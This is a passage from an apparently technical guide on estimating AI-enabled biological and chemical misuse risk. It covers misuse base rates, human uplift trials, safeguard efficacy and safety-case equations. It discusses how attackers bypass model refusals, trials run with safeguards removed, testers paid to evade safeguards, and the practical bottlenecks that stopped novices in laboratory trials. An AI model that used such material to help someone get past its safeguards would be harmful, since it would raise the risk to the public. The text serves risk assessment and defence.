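EFCOG's record of 39 sessions at the Savannah River nuclear site indicates how much work a pre-mortem creates. The sessions produced 1,232 risks, an average of 32 each. Projects that later graded their risks rated 40% of those from pre-mortems as low. Pre-mortems supplied 74% of the risks in the final registers, and later reviews of individual project activities added the other 26%. These percentages show that pre-mortems leave a substantial number of risks undiscovered, but not that they work better than the later reviews, which could only add risks the pre-mortems had missed.

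Important risks can be hard to spot in an unranked list of 32. EFCOG suggests giving each participant three sticky notes to place on the risks that worry them most. With a risk chain, a reviewer can instead estimate how much each answer would change the result, as in the table of invented answers, and start by checking the answers that would change it most.

Participants who depend on the developer are a more serious problem. Klein expects the exercise to make dissent safe, but an employee may still hold back an answer that could delay a release. The reviewer can collect the written answers before anyone reads them aloud, and should keep them on record. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who used pre-mortems in the US government, worked in a small, trusted group and kept no written record because a leak could undermine support for a strategy. They also worried that participants might use the exercise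 to weaken a plan or delay it in a futile attempt to remove every risk. Their concern about leaks is reasonable, but without a record an auditor cannot tell whether the developer ignored a warning. A confidential record that the auditor can read would be a better compromise.

Assumption-based planning can also produce an unmanageable list of assumptions, and Dewar and colleagues would have an organisation's leaders approve any cuts. At an AI developer, those leaders also decide whether to release the model, so an outside reviewer should see the full list. A warning can also come too late. Dewar describes a manufacturer whose plans assumed in late 2000 that the economy would keep booming. Its head of planning agreed to consider a downturn, but the market fell before the company had finished.

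There is less evidence for assumption-based planning than for pre-mortems. Dewar and colleagues accept that no short-term test can prove a planning method works, and suggest judging theirs by whether planners find it useful. That is a weak test, because planners may like a method that does not improve their plans. Dewar acknowledges in *Assumption-Based Planning* that the method also deliberately leaves out the future in which no assumption fails, so it cannot produce a plan from scratch. This limitation matters less to a reviewer, who already has the developer's base case for that future.

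A reviewer can use a pre-mortem to prepare for assumption-based planning, which takes more work. The pre-mortem comes first, while the developer can still change the model or its safeguards. Any answer that describes a possible failure after release, such as the two-month bypass, then needs a signpost, a hedging action and a person responsible for both.

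## Misuse base rates: how many people try, and how often they succeed

All the methods described so far depend on the evidence behind the inputs. In the worked example, the misuse base rate (N × p) is 0.002 successful attacks a year. For the most severe harms, there are very few successes to count. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates how often individuals or groups of up to five might start an epidemic. He cites a finding that bioterrorist attacks killed nine people between 1970 and 2019, and no terrorist has yet caused an epidemic.

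### What counts as an attempt

Failed attempts are easy to miss, partly because US law enforcement does not have to report every plot it stops. Public records show about eight incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, or 0.3 a year. Some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year actually intend to use ricin.

The definition of an attempt matters as much as secrecy. These counts come from two databases that Righetti uses:

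| What counts | Cases | Cases a year |
|---|---|---|
| An individual seeks any biological agent or toxin, 1993–2024 | 48 | 1.5 |
| The same, without toxins such as ricin | 13 | 0.4 |
| A group that would probably have sought a pandemic agent if it could, 1970–2024 | About 2.5, by one researcher's judgement | 0.05 |

Righetti counts an attempt as serious after a month of effort. He estimates that 32% of the people who get that far would continue for three months and 8% for a year, so requiring a year's effort would cut the count by a factor of about 12. The number of attempts (N) and the success rate (p) have to use the same definition. If N includes everyone who tries for a month but p comes from people who kept going for a year, their product could be up to about 12 times too high.

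Hidden failures distort the estimate less if the number of attempts (N) and the success rate (p) come from the same record. If there are 29 hidden failures for every known attempt, the true N is 30 times the recorded one and the true p is one-thirtieth of the recorded one, so their product, the base rate, stays the same. But some trials report uplift in percentage points, such as a rise in the success rate from 1% to 11%. The added successes are then 10% of all attempts, so leaving out hidden attempts understates the risk.

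### What a clean record can rule out

If attacks happen at random at a steady rate of λ a year, the chance of none in n years is e^(−λn). The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

λ = ln(20) / n ≈ 3 / n

Fifty years without an attack rule out only rates above about 6% a year. In the worked example, a base rate of 6% would mean 0.0024 added attacks a year, which is above the tolerance line of 0.001. One attack in those 50 years would raise the upper limit only to 9.5%. Reclassifying one borderline case as an attack therefore changes the limit modestly, although it raises the simple average from zero to 2% a year.

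A Bayesian estimate combines the record with a prior, the analyst's belief before seeing it. A convenient prior for a rate is the gamma distribution, which works like an imaginary record of a events in b years. After k real events in n real years, the average estimate is

(a + k) / (b + n)

The table applies this to 50 years without an attack. In the last column, the other inputs keep their base-case values.

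| Prior | Average before | Average after | Added attacks a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every rate equally likely (a = 1, b = 0) | None | 2% | 0.0008 |
| One event in 10 years | 10% | 1.7% | 0.0007 |
| One event in 500 years | 0.2% | 0.18% | 0.00007 |

The record changes the second analyst's estimate a lot but hardly changes the third's, because 50 years without an attack are likely at any low rate. The probability of such a record is 90% if attacks come once in 500 years and 99% if they come once in 5,000. The first prior produces a base rate ten times that of the worked example, even though it looks neutral. A reviewer should therefore ask which prior the estimate uses and test at least one other.

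### Published estimates

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, model a biological attack as a series of independent steps. More powerful actors have a better chance at each step, but there are far fewer of them. The model implies that if an attack happened, a powerful actor would probably be behind it. As the number of steps falls, weak actors can quickly become the more likely source.

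In a simplified example, 1,000 weak actors each have a 10% chance of succeeding at each step, and one strong actor has a 90% chance. If there are six steps, the expected number of successes is 0.001 for the weak actors combined and 0.53 for the strong actor. If there are two steps, it is 10 for the weak actors and 0.81 for the strong actor.

Righetti's estimate has a similar pattern. The last column here multiplies his central values:

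| Group | People | Could make a virus | Could overcome practical obstacles | Would try, per million a year | Releases a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate in laboratory biology | 150,000 | 20% | 67% | 0.3 | 0.0060 |
| Bachelor's degree in science or engineering | 20 million | 1% | 26% | 0.03 | 0.0016 |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% | 26% | 0.01 | 0.0005 |

Fewer than one in a thousand of these people have biology doctorates, but those who do account for about three quarters of the releases. Righetti gives each release a 20% chance of causing an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths. In his simulation, the yearly chance of such an epidemic is 0.15%, with a 90% interval of 0.02% to 1.4%.

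If people without the necessary skills try at the same rates, his figures imply about 2.6 serious attempts a year, of which one in 1,600 causes an epidemic. Both numbers are close to the invented inputs in the worked example. The attempt rate is about six times the recorded rate of cases that did not involve toxins, so the model implies that most attempts stay hidden.

Six specialists and five forecasters reviewed the model and gave a median estimate of 0.1% a year, with a range of 0.01% to 1%. This is weak confirmation because they had read Righetti's reasoning first. Some of their 90% ranges did not overlap.

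Ordinary cyberattacks are common enough to count, so secrecy and definitions are bigger problems than rarity. Even so, SaferAI's experts disagreed most about quantities such as the number of attackers. No cyberattack has yet killed thousands of people, so the 3/n limit applies to attacks on that scale too, and ransomware counts are little help in estimating how likely they are.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's survey

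*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) is the largest survey of expert opinion on AI and biological weapons. It surveyed 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, who have strong records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Of the experts, 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 24% in biosecurity only and 17% in laboratory biology only. Participants estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, first without conditions and then under 13 scenarios for what AI could do.

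| Condition | Median expert's estimate for the year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards were closed model weights, protection against attempts to bypass a model's refusals, and a legal requirement that makers of synthetic DNA screen customers and orders. The superforecasters and the experts gave similar answers to the AI scenarios.

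The 0.3% figure is not quite a misuse base rate, because "human-caused" could include a laboratory accident and because an unconditional forecast for 2028 already allows for whatever AI progress the respondents expected by then. A developer also cannot treat the fall from 1.25% to 0.4% as the effect of its own safeguards, because part of it comes from DNA screening.

Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. The median expert's answers implied that the relevant risk was then 1.5%. That may be too high, since respondents who expected the result in the 2030s may have imagined an AI with many other abilities. The institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* reports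 that most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates for 2028 after seeing the results of a laboratory trial.

Survey respondents disagreed very widely, which the medians do not show. The chart of risk forecasts in the institute's summary gives 95% confidence intervals for the median, which indicate how precisely the survey estimates the median, not how widely the answers vary. Righetti, who also draws on the survey, reports the spread of answers to a related question about what share of people would spend at least a month of 2026 trying to create an epidemic weapon.

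| Group | Central answer | Range of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 30,000 to 1 in 30 million |
| Non-experts | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100 million |

For Righetti's 150,000 people with biology doctorates, that range means anywhere from five attempts a year to one every 200 years. Two respondents gave answers as high as one in 1,000. Righetti treated the results as an upper limit, found some of the numbers absurd and suspected that people had misread the question. Respondents were also split on whether a virus design capable of causing an epidemic already exists.

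These opinions differ so widely that the choice of average affects the estimate, as it did in Bates's survey. A developer who cites the median should therefore publish the individual answers too.

The follow-up found that forecasts moved much closer together once respondents had seen the trial results and one another's estimates. The trial results may have settled some disagreements, but people also tend to move towards a group's view, so the narrower range is not necessarily more accurate.

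### A rate borrowed from shootings

When modellers have no data on how often an event occurs, they use the rate of a different event. *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (Kim and Potluri, 2025) estimates the harm that a language model's instructions for chemical or biological weapons could do. It multiplies the chance that a novice succeeds by the average casualties in past attacks, then by a yearly rate of occurrence. For the nerve agent sarin, a small open model with weakened safeguards scored 18.94 expected casualties per incident, or 568 a year at 30 incidents a year.

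The 30 is described as the number of mass murders in 2017, but it comes from an FBI report on active-shooter incidents in the United States, which include attacks where nobody dies. Using 30 as N also assumes that as many people would try to make sarin each year as now carry out public shootings. Kim and Potluri use the same 30 for anthrax, so adding the two totals would count the same attackers twice.

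Their own table of past attacks lists five major sarin events since 1975, or about 0.1 a year. Using that rate would give about 1.9 casualties a year, 300 times lower. This rate isn't right either, because the five are completed attacks from around the world and N should count attempts, but the choice of proxy clearly changes the answer by a factor of hundreds. A reviewer can also check how often the model predicts a successful attack. With a success rate of 0.82%, 30 attempts a year would produce a successful sarin attack about every four years, with an average of 2,315 casualties.

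Kim and Potluri compared their success rates with the judgements of two annotators with doctoral-level training. For anthrax, the annotators' figure was 14 times higher. They report no similar check on the rate of occurrence. They describe the scores as order-of-magnitude estimates that are reliable for comparing safety measures. The rate does not affect those comparisons because it multiplies every score equally, but it does affect the comparison with yearly road deaths that they also suggest.

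### When AI changes the number who try

In Righetti's main AI scenario, AI help raises the share of people who could make a virus from 20% to 40% among those with biology doctorates, from 1% to 11% among science and engineering graduates, and from 0.1% to 1% among everyone else. Righetti also assumes that twice as many people without doctorates would try, because they would know their chances had improved. With these changes, the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.05%.

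Recalculating with his central values shows that the extra attempts account for nearly half of the increase. An analyst who took N from past records and U from a laboratory trial would miss that share, even if both numbers were correct. Righetti gets a similar result when he varies the inputs for graduates alone. Expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only the graduates' laboratory success rate rises to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their rate of attempts rises to one per million. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year.

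The rate of attempts by people without doctorates therefore deserves a close check, and Righetti's figures for it conflict. In his main text, he compares it with, among other things, the rate of plots to assassinate US presidents, which he puts at 32 per 400 million person-years, or about 0.1 per million. That is about 30 times too high. There have been 32 plots since the Second World War among an average of 175 million adults, which is one plot per 400 million person-years, the rate he gives in his appendix.

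According to the appendix, about one person in a billion would make a serious attempt each year, but the model uses one in 33 million for graduates and one in 100 million for others. Using one in a billion for both groups lowers the risk without AI only slightly, from 0.16% to 0.12%. With AI, and with attempts still doubling, the risk falls from 1.1% to 0.3%. An input that has little effect on the risk without AI can therefore have a large effect on the estimate of how much risk AI adds.

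The forecasters in the follow-up survey expected uplift to have a smaller effect. They predicted that the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double if a repeat of the laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift. Their forecast is consistent with more attempts, because the overall likelihood may include outbreaks from accidents and state programmes, and helping novices would hardly affect those.

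### Whether the past is a guide

Past rates reflect obstacles that a modeller may not think to include, such as attackers losing interest or preferring familiar weapons. Righetti notes that al-Qaeda and ISIS directed their scientists towards weapons that do not spread from person to person. COVID-19 does not seem to have made biological weapons more prominent in either group's thinking.

Past misuse rates may be a poor guide to the future because attacks may have been rare for lack of means rather than lack of motive. The Effective Altruism Forum post *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* attributes the rarity of bioterrorism mostly to technological limits and argues that many people would want to cause a catastrophe if the technology were widely available. Motives also change, as when jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the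 2010s.

Both arguments can be right because they apply to different inputs. The historical record is reasonable evidence for the misuse base rate, which describes a world without the AI model, but much weaker evidence for how many people would try once the model made success more likely.

The behavior of people who already have the means is some evidence about motive. Righetti's figures imply that about 20,000 people with biology doctorates could make and release a virus today. Suppose there had been that many for 20 years and none had released a virus. By the 3/n rule, their yearly rate would be below 7.5 per million, a limit 25 times Righetti's estimate. If AI gave the same ability to about a million people, as in his scenario, those 20 years without a release would not rule out seven releases a year.

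## Uplift: how much the model adds

Researchers usually measure uplift (U), the model's effect on an attempt's chance of success, in a trial. They give one group of people the model, give a similar group only the internet, and divide one success rate by the other:

U = success rate with the model ÷ success rate without it

Published uplift ratios range from below 1 to above 5. Much of the difference comes from what each trial compared, so a reviewer needs to know a trial's design before using its figure.

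### What the ratio depends on

In the worked example, p is the chance of success without AI, so the comparison group must not have AI. Some trials compare two models instead. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains an AI model. Those using Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with the older Claude Opus 4.6, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This is a sensible way to measure what a new model adds to an old one, but entering 1.8 as U would leave out the help the old model already gave. The 1.8 is also a ratio of working times, not of success rates.

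The trial must test the model with its safeguards switched off, because the formula accounts for them separately. If safeguards that remove 98% of the added risk stayed on, a true uplift of 3 would appear as 1.04. A developer who entered 1.04 would count the safeguards twice and get an estimate fifty times too low.

The uplift ratio can vary between tasks within one study. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices biology problems on a computer. On a test of practical virology, people with language models scored 27.7% and people with only the internet scored 5.1%, a ratio of 5.4. On a long design problem, the group with language models scored slightly lower, at 53.4% against 58.2%. Zhang and colleagues suspect this happened because everyone had received the key research paper, so the control group did not have to find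 it.

Evidence conflicts on whether a model helps people more when they know less about a subject. Experts who tested Claude Mythos Preview for Anthropic found it most helpful on subjects they knew least about, although one of them warned that people may not recognise errors outside their own field. In OpenAI's 2024 study of GPT-4, however, access to the model raised the accuracy of answers by 0.88 points out of ten among 50 experts and by only 0.25 among 50 students, though neither gain was statistically significant.

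Giving participants more time can raise or lower the uplift ratio. In the computer-based study, assisted novices improved over the hours on most tests while the control group barely did, so a longer trial would show more uplift. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory trial in which the opposite seems to have happened. Half of the assisted group had learned to grow cells by day 31, and half of the control group by day 45. A trial that stopped after a month would probably have reported a higher ratio than one that lasted eight weeks.

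### The human trials

OpenAI's study and one by RAND, both from early 2024, are now mostly of historical interest. RAND had 36 people, from novices to experts, plan a biological attack, and found no significant difference between the plans made with a language model and those made without one. The participants used public models, whose refusals hindered them.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed a human trial for only one of seven AI developers, Anthropic. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group used only basic internet resources, while others also used Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans, and Anthropic reported that those written with Claude Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as the control group's. In TIME's *New Claude Model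 Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, described the performance as "significantly greater" than with Google search or earlier models. Anthropic tightened the model's safeguards as a precaution because it could no longer rule out uplift to people with basic technical training.

Later that year the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported a larger effect. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, models made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible laboratory protocol for recreating a virus. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) watched ten novices attempt a common procedure, but the sample was too small for a statistically significant result.

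The trial by Hong and colleagues is much larger, and the forecasters in the follow-up survey saw its results. From June to August 2025, 153 novices worked alone on laboratory tasks that mimic the production of a virus, using a harmless stand-in. About half could use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The table compares the trial's main results with the overall figure from Zhang and colleagues.

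| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues: all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Hong and colleagues: growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Hong and colleagues: a typical single task, from a statistical model | – | – | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |
| Zhang and colleagues: all computer-based tests | Over 17% | About 5% | 4.16 (odds) | 2.63 to 6.87 |

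Zhang and colleagues describe assisted novices as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, and the success rates differ by a factor of about 3.5. The two ratios are nearly equal when success is very rare, so 4.16 might be the better multiplier for an attack with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, assuming the odds ratio stays the same when a task gets much harder.

An easy task limits how high the uplift ratio can go. More than half of the control group learned to grow cells, so the ratio would have been only 1.8 even if everyone with a model had succeeded.

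Very hard tasks cause a different problem, because U has no value when nobody succeeds with or without the model. In a trial that Anthropic published in April 2026, biologists with doctorates had 16 hours to write a full protocol for a difficult virology procedure. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. Protocols written with Claude Mythos Preview (12 people) averaged 4.3 critical failures, against 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6 (10 people). The Mythos group scored 64% overall, while the six people with only the internet scored 37%. Although the Mythos group did much better, every protocol in the trial contained at least two critical failures, so the success rate was zero in each group and calculating U would mean dividing zero by zero.

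Even the ratio of scores can be misleading. Anthropic measured a ratio of 1.97 for Claude Opus 4.5 and later 1.7 for Mythos Preview, although Opus 4.5 users made more critical failures (5.6 on average) than Mythos Preview users. The better model got the lower ratio, presumably because the two trials had separate control groups and different conditions.

### How "not significant" turns into "no uplift"

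In the laboratory trial's main comparison, 4 of 77 people with models completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 without. A developer could truthfully report that the trial found no significant uplift, and then set U to 1. Because the formula multiplies by U − 1, the estimated added risk would be zero whatever the other inputs were, even if attempts rose a thousandfold and the safeguards failed completely.

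The counts support a much weaker conclusion, which a reviewer can work out by hand:

1. Divide the success rates: (4/77) ÷ (5/76) = 0.79.
2. Calculate the standard error of the ratio's logarithm: √(1/4 − 1/77 + 1/5 − 1/76) = 0.65.
3. Take the natural logarithm of 0.79, which is −0.24, and go 1.96 standard errors either side. This gives −1.51 to 1.04.
4. Convert back from logarithms: 0.22 to 2.83.

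Hong and colleagues' upper end is 2.62 because they used a method that works better with small counts. On either calculation, the data are consistent with a model that misleads most of its users and with one that nearly triples their chances. A developer who enters 1 is presenting one value from that range as the finding.

The next table shows the worked example with several values of U. In the last column, the other three inputs vary over their lognormal distributions.

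| U | Source | Added attacks a year, others at base case | Expected added attacks a year, others uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Not significant" read as "no effect" | 0 | 0 |
| 2.5 | Scores for plans in Anthropic's 2025 trial | 0.00006 | 0.00032 |
| 2.83 | Upper end of the interval above | 0.000073 | 0.00039 |
| 3 | Base case | 0.00008 | 0.00043 |
| 5 | Feasible protocols, UK AI Security Institute | 0.00016 | 0.00086 |
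| 5.4 | Virology test, Zhang and colleagues | 0.00018 | 0.00095 |

Replacing the uplift of 3 with the upper end lowers the estimate by 9%, from 0.00008 to 0.000073. On this evidence, the developer's base case is slightly cautious, and the top of its range, an uplift of 9, looks too high for novices using the models of mid-2025. The trial is therefore reassuring, though much less so than a zero would be. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary from the organisation that ran the trial, describes the result as giving "some confidence there was not a large effect", which is about right.

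The trial had too few successes to estimate the effect more precisely. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the control group to finish, but only 6.6% did. They calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds and a 36% chance of detecting a doubling. The interval accounts only for chance differences between participants, not for newer models or for attackers who differ from Boston undergraduates.

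### From a test score to an attack

Most of the values in that table come from tests and written plans, which are some way from an attack.

| Stage | Has anyone measured uplift here? | What the result leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions | Yes, by Zhang and colleagues | Whether a person can act on the answers |
| Written plan | Yes, by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute | Whether anyone can carry out the plan |
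| Laboratory tasks | Yes, by Hong and colleagues | Obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the tasks into one project |
| Full attack | Not for biological weapons | – |

Cyberattacks are different because researchers can safely stage a complete attack on a test network. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* did this with people of several skill levels and 2025 models. Uplift on three complete attacks was mostly not significant, and almost nobody finished the harder attacks with or without AI.

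Treating uplift at one stage as uplift on the whole attack usually makes the estimate too high. Suppose 10 people in 100 can write a workable plan alone and 40 can with a model, an uplift of 4. Two of the original 10 have the practical skill to carry out the plan. The 30 newcomers are less able, and only one of them has that skill. Successes rise from two to three, so the uplift on the whole attack is 1.5. The estimate can also be too low. If a model multiplied the chance of success by 1.4 at each of five stages, the uplift on the whole attack would be 5.4.

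Ignoring a bottleneck makes the estimate too low. If a model raises the chance of completing each of three steps from 20% to 60%, but 99% of people fail a fourth step with or without it, the true uplift is a factor of 27. Yet in a trial with 77 people in each group, there is an 85% chance that nobody in the assisted group finishes. The researchers would probably see no successes in either group and conclude that the model didn't help. If a later model then solved the fourth step, the risk would jump, and researchers relying on the trial wouldn't expect it.

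Something like this may have happened in the laboratory trial. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. One task required people to choose the right materials and method before starting bench work. Of the 60 people in the assisted group who ordered materials, 31 used the wrong materials or the wrong method in their last attempt. The models often gave incorrect advice. Of the 29 who chose correctly, 12 (41%) succeeded. If all 60 had chosen correctly and succeeded at the same rate, the ratio for that task would have been about 1.8 instead of 0.85. That estimate is probably too high, since people who choose correctly may also be better at bench work.

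Rodriguez and colleagues report that the models of 2026 no longer make these mistakes, but other bottlenecks remain. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) used 20 real decisions from drug discovery and genomics to test whether AI agents can decide which experiment a laboratory should run next. In September 2026, the two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. But one-sentence hints showed that the agents had the relevant knowledge, so this weakness may not last.

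People disagree about how much protection the need for hands-on skill provides. Jia, Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that biosecurity experts rely too much on this protection, because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The cell-growing result partly supports them, since more than half of the control group learned a supposedly difficult skill from the internet alone. But only 6.6% completed all the core tasks, which is evidence that combining such skills is much harder.

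### How soon an uplift figure expires

The best laboratory evidence on novices describes models several generations old. The trial that produced it ended on 22 August 2025, and its results appeared on 18 February 2026. In April, Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.4% on a virology test, compared with 48.3% for Opus 4.6 and 22.1% for human experts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 followed on 9 June, and another for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September.

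Progress is too uneven to correct for this with a simple trend. Protocols written with Opus 4.6 had more critical failures than those written with the older Opus 4.5, possibly because the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three.

Uplift can also rise while the model stays the same. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often beat the novices who were using them, scoring 49.2% against 25.3% on one test. Those novices could have improved a lot by learning when to trust the model.

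An expiry date would commit the developer to stop relying on an uplift figure after that date. The worked example gives a way to set one. With the other inputs uncertain, the estimate reaches the tolerance line when uplift rises from 3 to 5.7. That would take about 15 months if U − 1 doubled every year, and about seven months if it doubled every six months. Both growth rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real one. A figure valid for only seven months would have expired about a month after the laboratory trial's results came out.

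It is better to have an uplift figure expire after a specified event than on a fixed date. The figure could lapse when the developer releases a more capable model, or when a model gets past a step that had stopped everyone in the trial. Until it has a new figure, the developer would use the high-risk end of its uplift range. In the worked example, that is an uplift of 9, which raises the expected frequency to 0.0017 attacks a year, above the threshold.

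Repeating an eight-week trial for every release is impractical, but a developer can test each new model on the questions that earlier models failed and run a full trial less often. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* urges Anthropic to expand its human trials. It also notes that Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to give significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds, and now focuses on whether they can replace or speed up experts. Assuming significant help is cautious when the last measurement is out of date, but it doesn't give reviewers a current value of U for novices.

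## Safeguard efficacy: how much of the added risk is removed

An uplift figure describes a model with its safeguards off. If the uplift is large, the developer has to rely on safeguard efficacy (e) to keep the estimate below the tolerance line. The added risk is proportional to leakage, 1 − e, so when efficacy is close to 100%, a small change in efficacy makes a large difference to the risk. In the worked example:

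| Efficacy | Leakage | Added attacks a year | Compared with the base case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 0.00004 | Half |
| 98% (base case) | 2% | 0.00008 | – |
| 96% | 4% | 0.00016 | 2 times |
| 80% | 20% | 0.0008 | 10 times |
| 0% (complete failure) | 100% | 0.004 | 50 times |

High efficacy is also hard to demonstrate. By the 3/n rule, testers would have to run about 150 realistic attacks without a single success to rule out leakage above 2% with 95% confidence. Ruling out leakage above 0.2% would take about 1,500.

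Even a small chance of complete failure limits the efficacy a developer can claim. If there is a 1% chance that the safeguards are off for a whole year, expected leakage rises from 2% in the base case to 0.99 × 2% + 1%, or about 3%. A developer that claims 99.8% efficacy is therefore also claiming that the chance of such a failure is below 0.2%. A reviewer should ask for evidence of this, because Anthropic's filters were off for contractors for eleven months.

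### Risk achievement worth

Nuclear engineers use risk achievement worth to measure how much a plant depends on one safety feature. It is the risk if the feature has failed, divided by the present risk. Vesely, Davis and colleagues defined it for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications* (1983), to identify the features that most need to stay reliable. They paired it with risk reduction worth, which identifies the improvements that would reduce risk most.

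For the safeguards in the worked example, risk achievement worth is 0.004 / 0.00008 = 50. The other three inputs cancel, leaving 1 / (1 − e), so a reviewer can calculate it without knowing how many people attempt an attack. The tolerance line is 12.5 times the base case, so a complete failure lasting all year would push the risk above it. Risk achievement worth rises with efficacy, reaching 500 at 99.8%, because the estimate depends more on the safeguards continuing to work.

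If the risk includes attacks that would have succeeded without the model, the ratio is only 2.9, with 0.006 attacks a year when the safeguards are off and 0.00208 when they are on. A developer should state which risk it used. The measure also ignores how likely the safeguards are to fail. NRC's *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* describes using such measures to sort plant components into categories, with an expert panel making the final decision.

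### Safeguards that add time to an attempt

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) models safeguards as reducing risk by making attempts take longer, so that some attackers run out of patience. The model covers novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend.

| Input | Meaning | Source |
|---|---|---|
| a | Attempts a year | Experts on the threat |
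| D | Expected damage from a successful attempt | Experts on the threat |
| f(t) | How the time t that attackers will invest varies between attempts | Experts on the threat |
| p_none(t) | Chance of success after time t without the AI model | Experts on the threat |
| p_pre(t) | Chance of success after time t with the unguarded model | The same experts, using capability tests |
| Q | Harmful requests an attacker makes per unit of time with the unguarded model | The same experts, using capability tests |
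| E(r) | Total time spent getting r requests past the safeguards | Testers paid to evade the safeguards |

In each situation, the risk is the number of attempts, times the damage, times the average chance of success:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The added risk is R with the safeguarded model minus R with no model. The chance of success with the safeguarded model, p_post, comes from shifting the unguarded curve:

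p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Making r requests takes r/Q of working time. With safeguards, an attacker needs an extra E(r) to make the same progress.

As an invented example, suppose that each day of work adds 0.00001 to the chance of success without AI and 0.00003 with the unguarded model, an uplift of 3. Getting past the safeguards takes 30 days, after which they cause no further delay.

| Attacker gives up after | Success without the model | Success, unguarded model | Success, safeguarded model | Efficacy |
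|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 days | 0.0004 | 0.0012 | 0.0004 | 100% |
| 100 days | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.0021 | 45% |
| 300 days | 0.003 | 0.009 | 0.0081 | 15% |

The same safeguards remove all the added risk from impatient attackers and very little from persistent ones. A single efficacy figure therefore depends on how long attackers are assumed to persist. Righetti estimates that 8% of people who try for a month would continue for a year, and those few could account for much of the remaining risk.

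### Checking the equations

In the May 2025 paper, equation 2, which gives the risk with no model, uses p_pre where it should use p_none. As printed, the safeguarded model's risk would be compared with the unguarded model's, so the added risk could never be above zero and every release would look safe. This is almost certainly a misprint, since the text describes the calculation correctly and lists p_none among the inputs, but no equation uses it. A reviewer would catch the mistake by recalculating a result.

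Once the misprint is corrected, the equations wrongly imply that the safeguarded model prevents some attacks. The attacker who gives up after 40 days gets only 10 days of help from the model, which gives a success rate of 0.0003, lower than the 0.0004 they would have had working alone. Real attackers could stop using the model, so the table above uses whichever chance of success is higher. Without that correction, false reductions from impatient attackers would offset real increases from persistent ones.

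### The six assumptions and the failure simulation

Clymer and colleagues accept that some of the model's assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative:

1. Novices succeed only if they spend at least two weeks on an attempt.
2. The number of attempts a year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over time.
3. Attempts are independent of one another.
4. The AI model affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt needs.
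5. Novices make the same requests, in the same order, as they would to an unguarded model, but spend more time evading safeguards.
6. Novices aim for a fixed number of requests a day and gain little from making more.

The second assumption leaves out new attackers drawn in by the model, which could make the worked example's estimate 27 times too low. The fourth assumes that AI does not make a successful attack more damaging.

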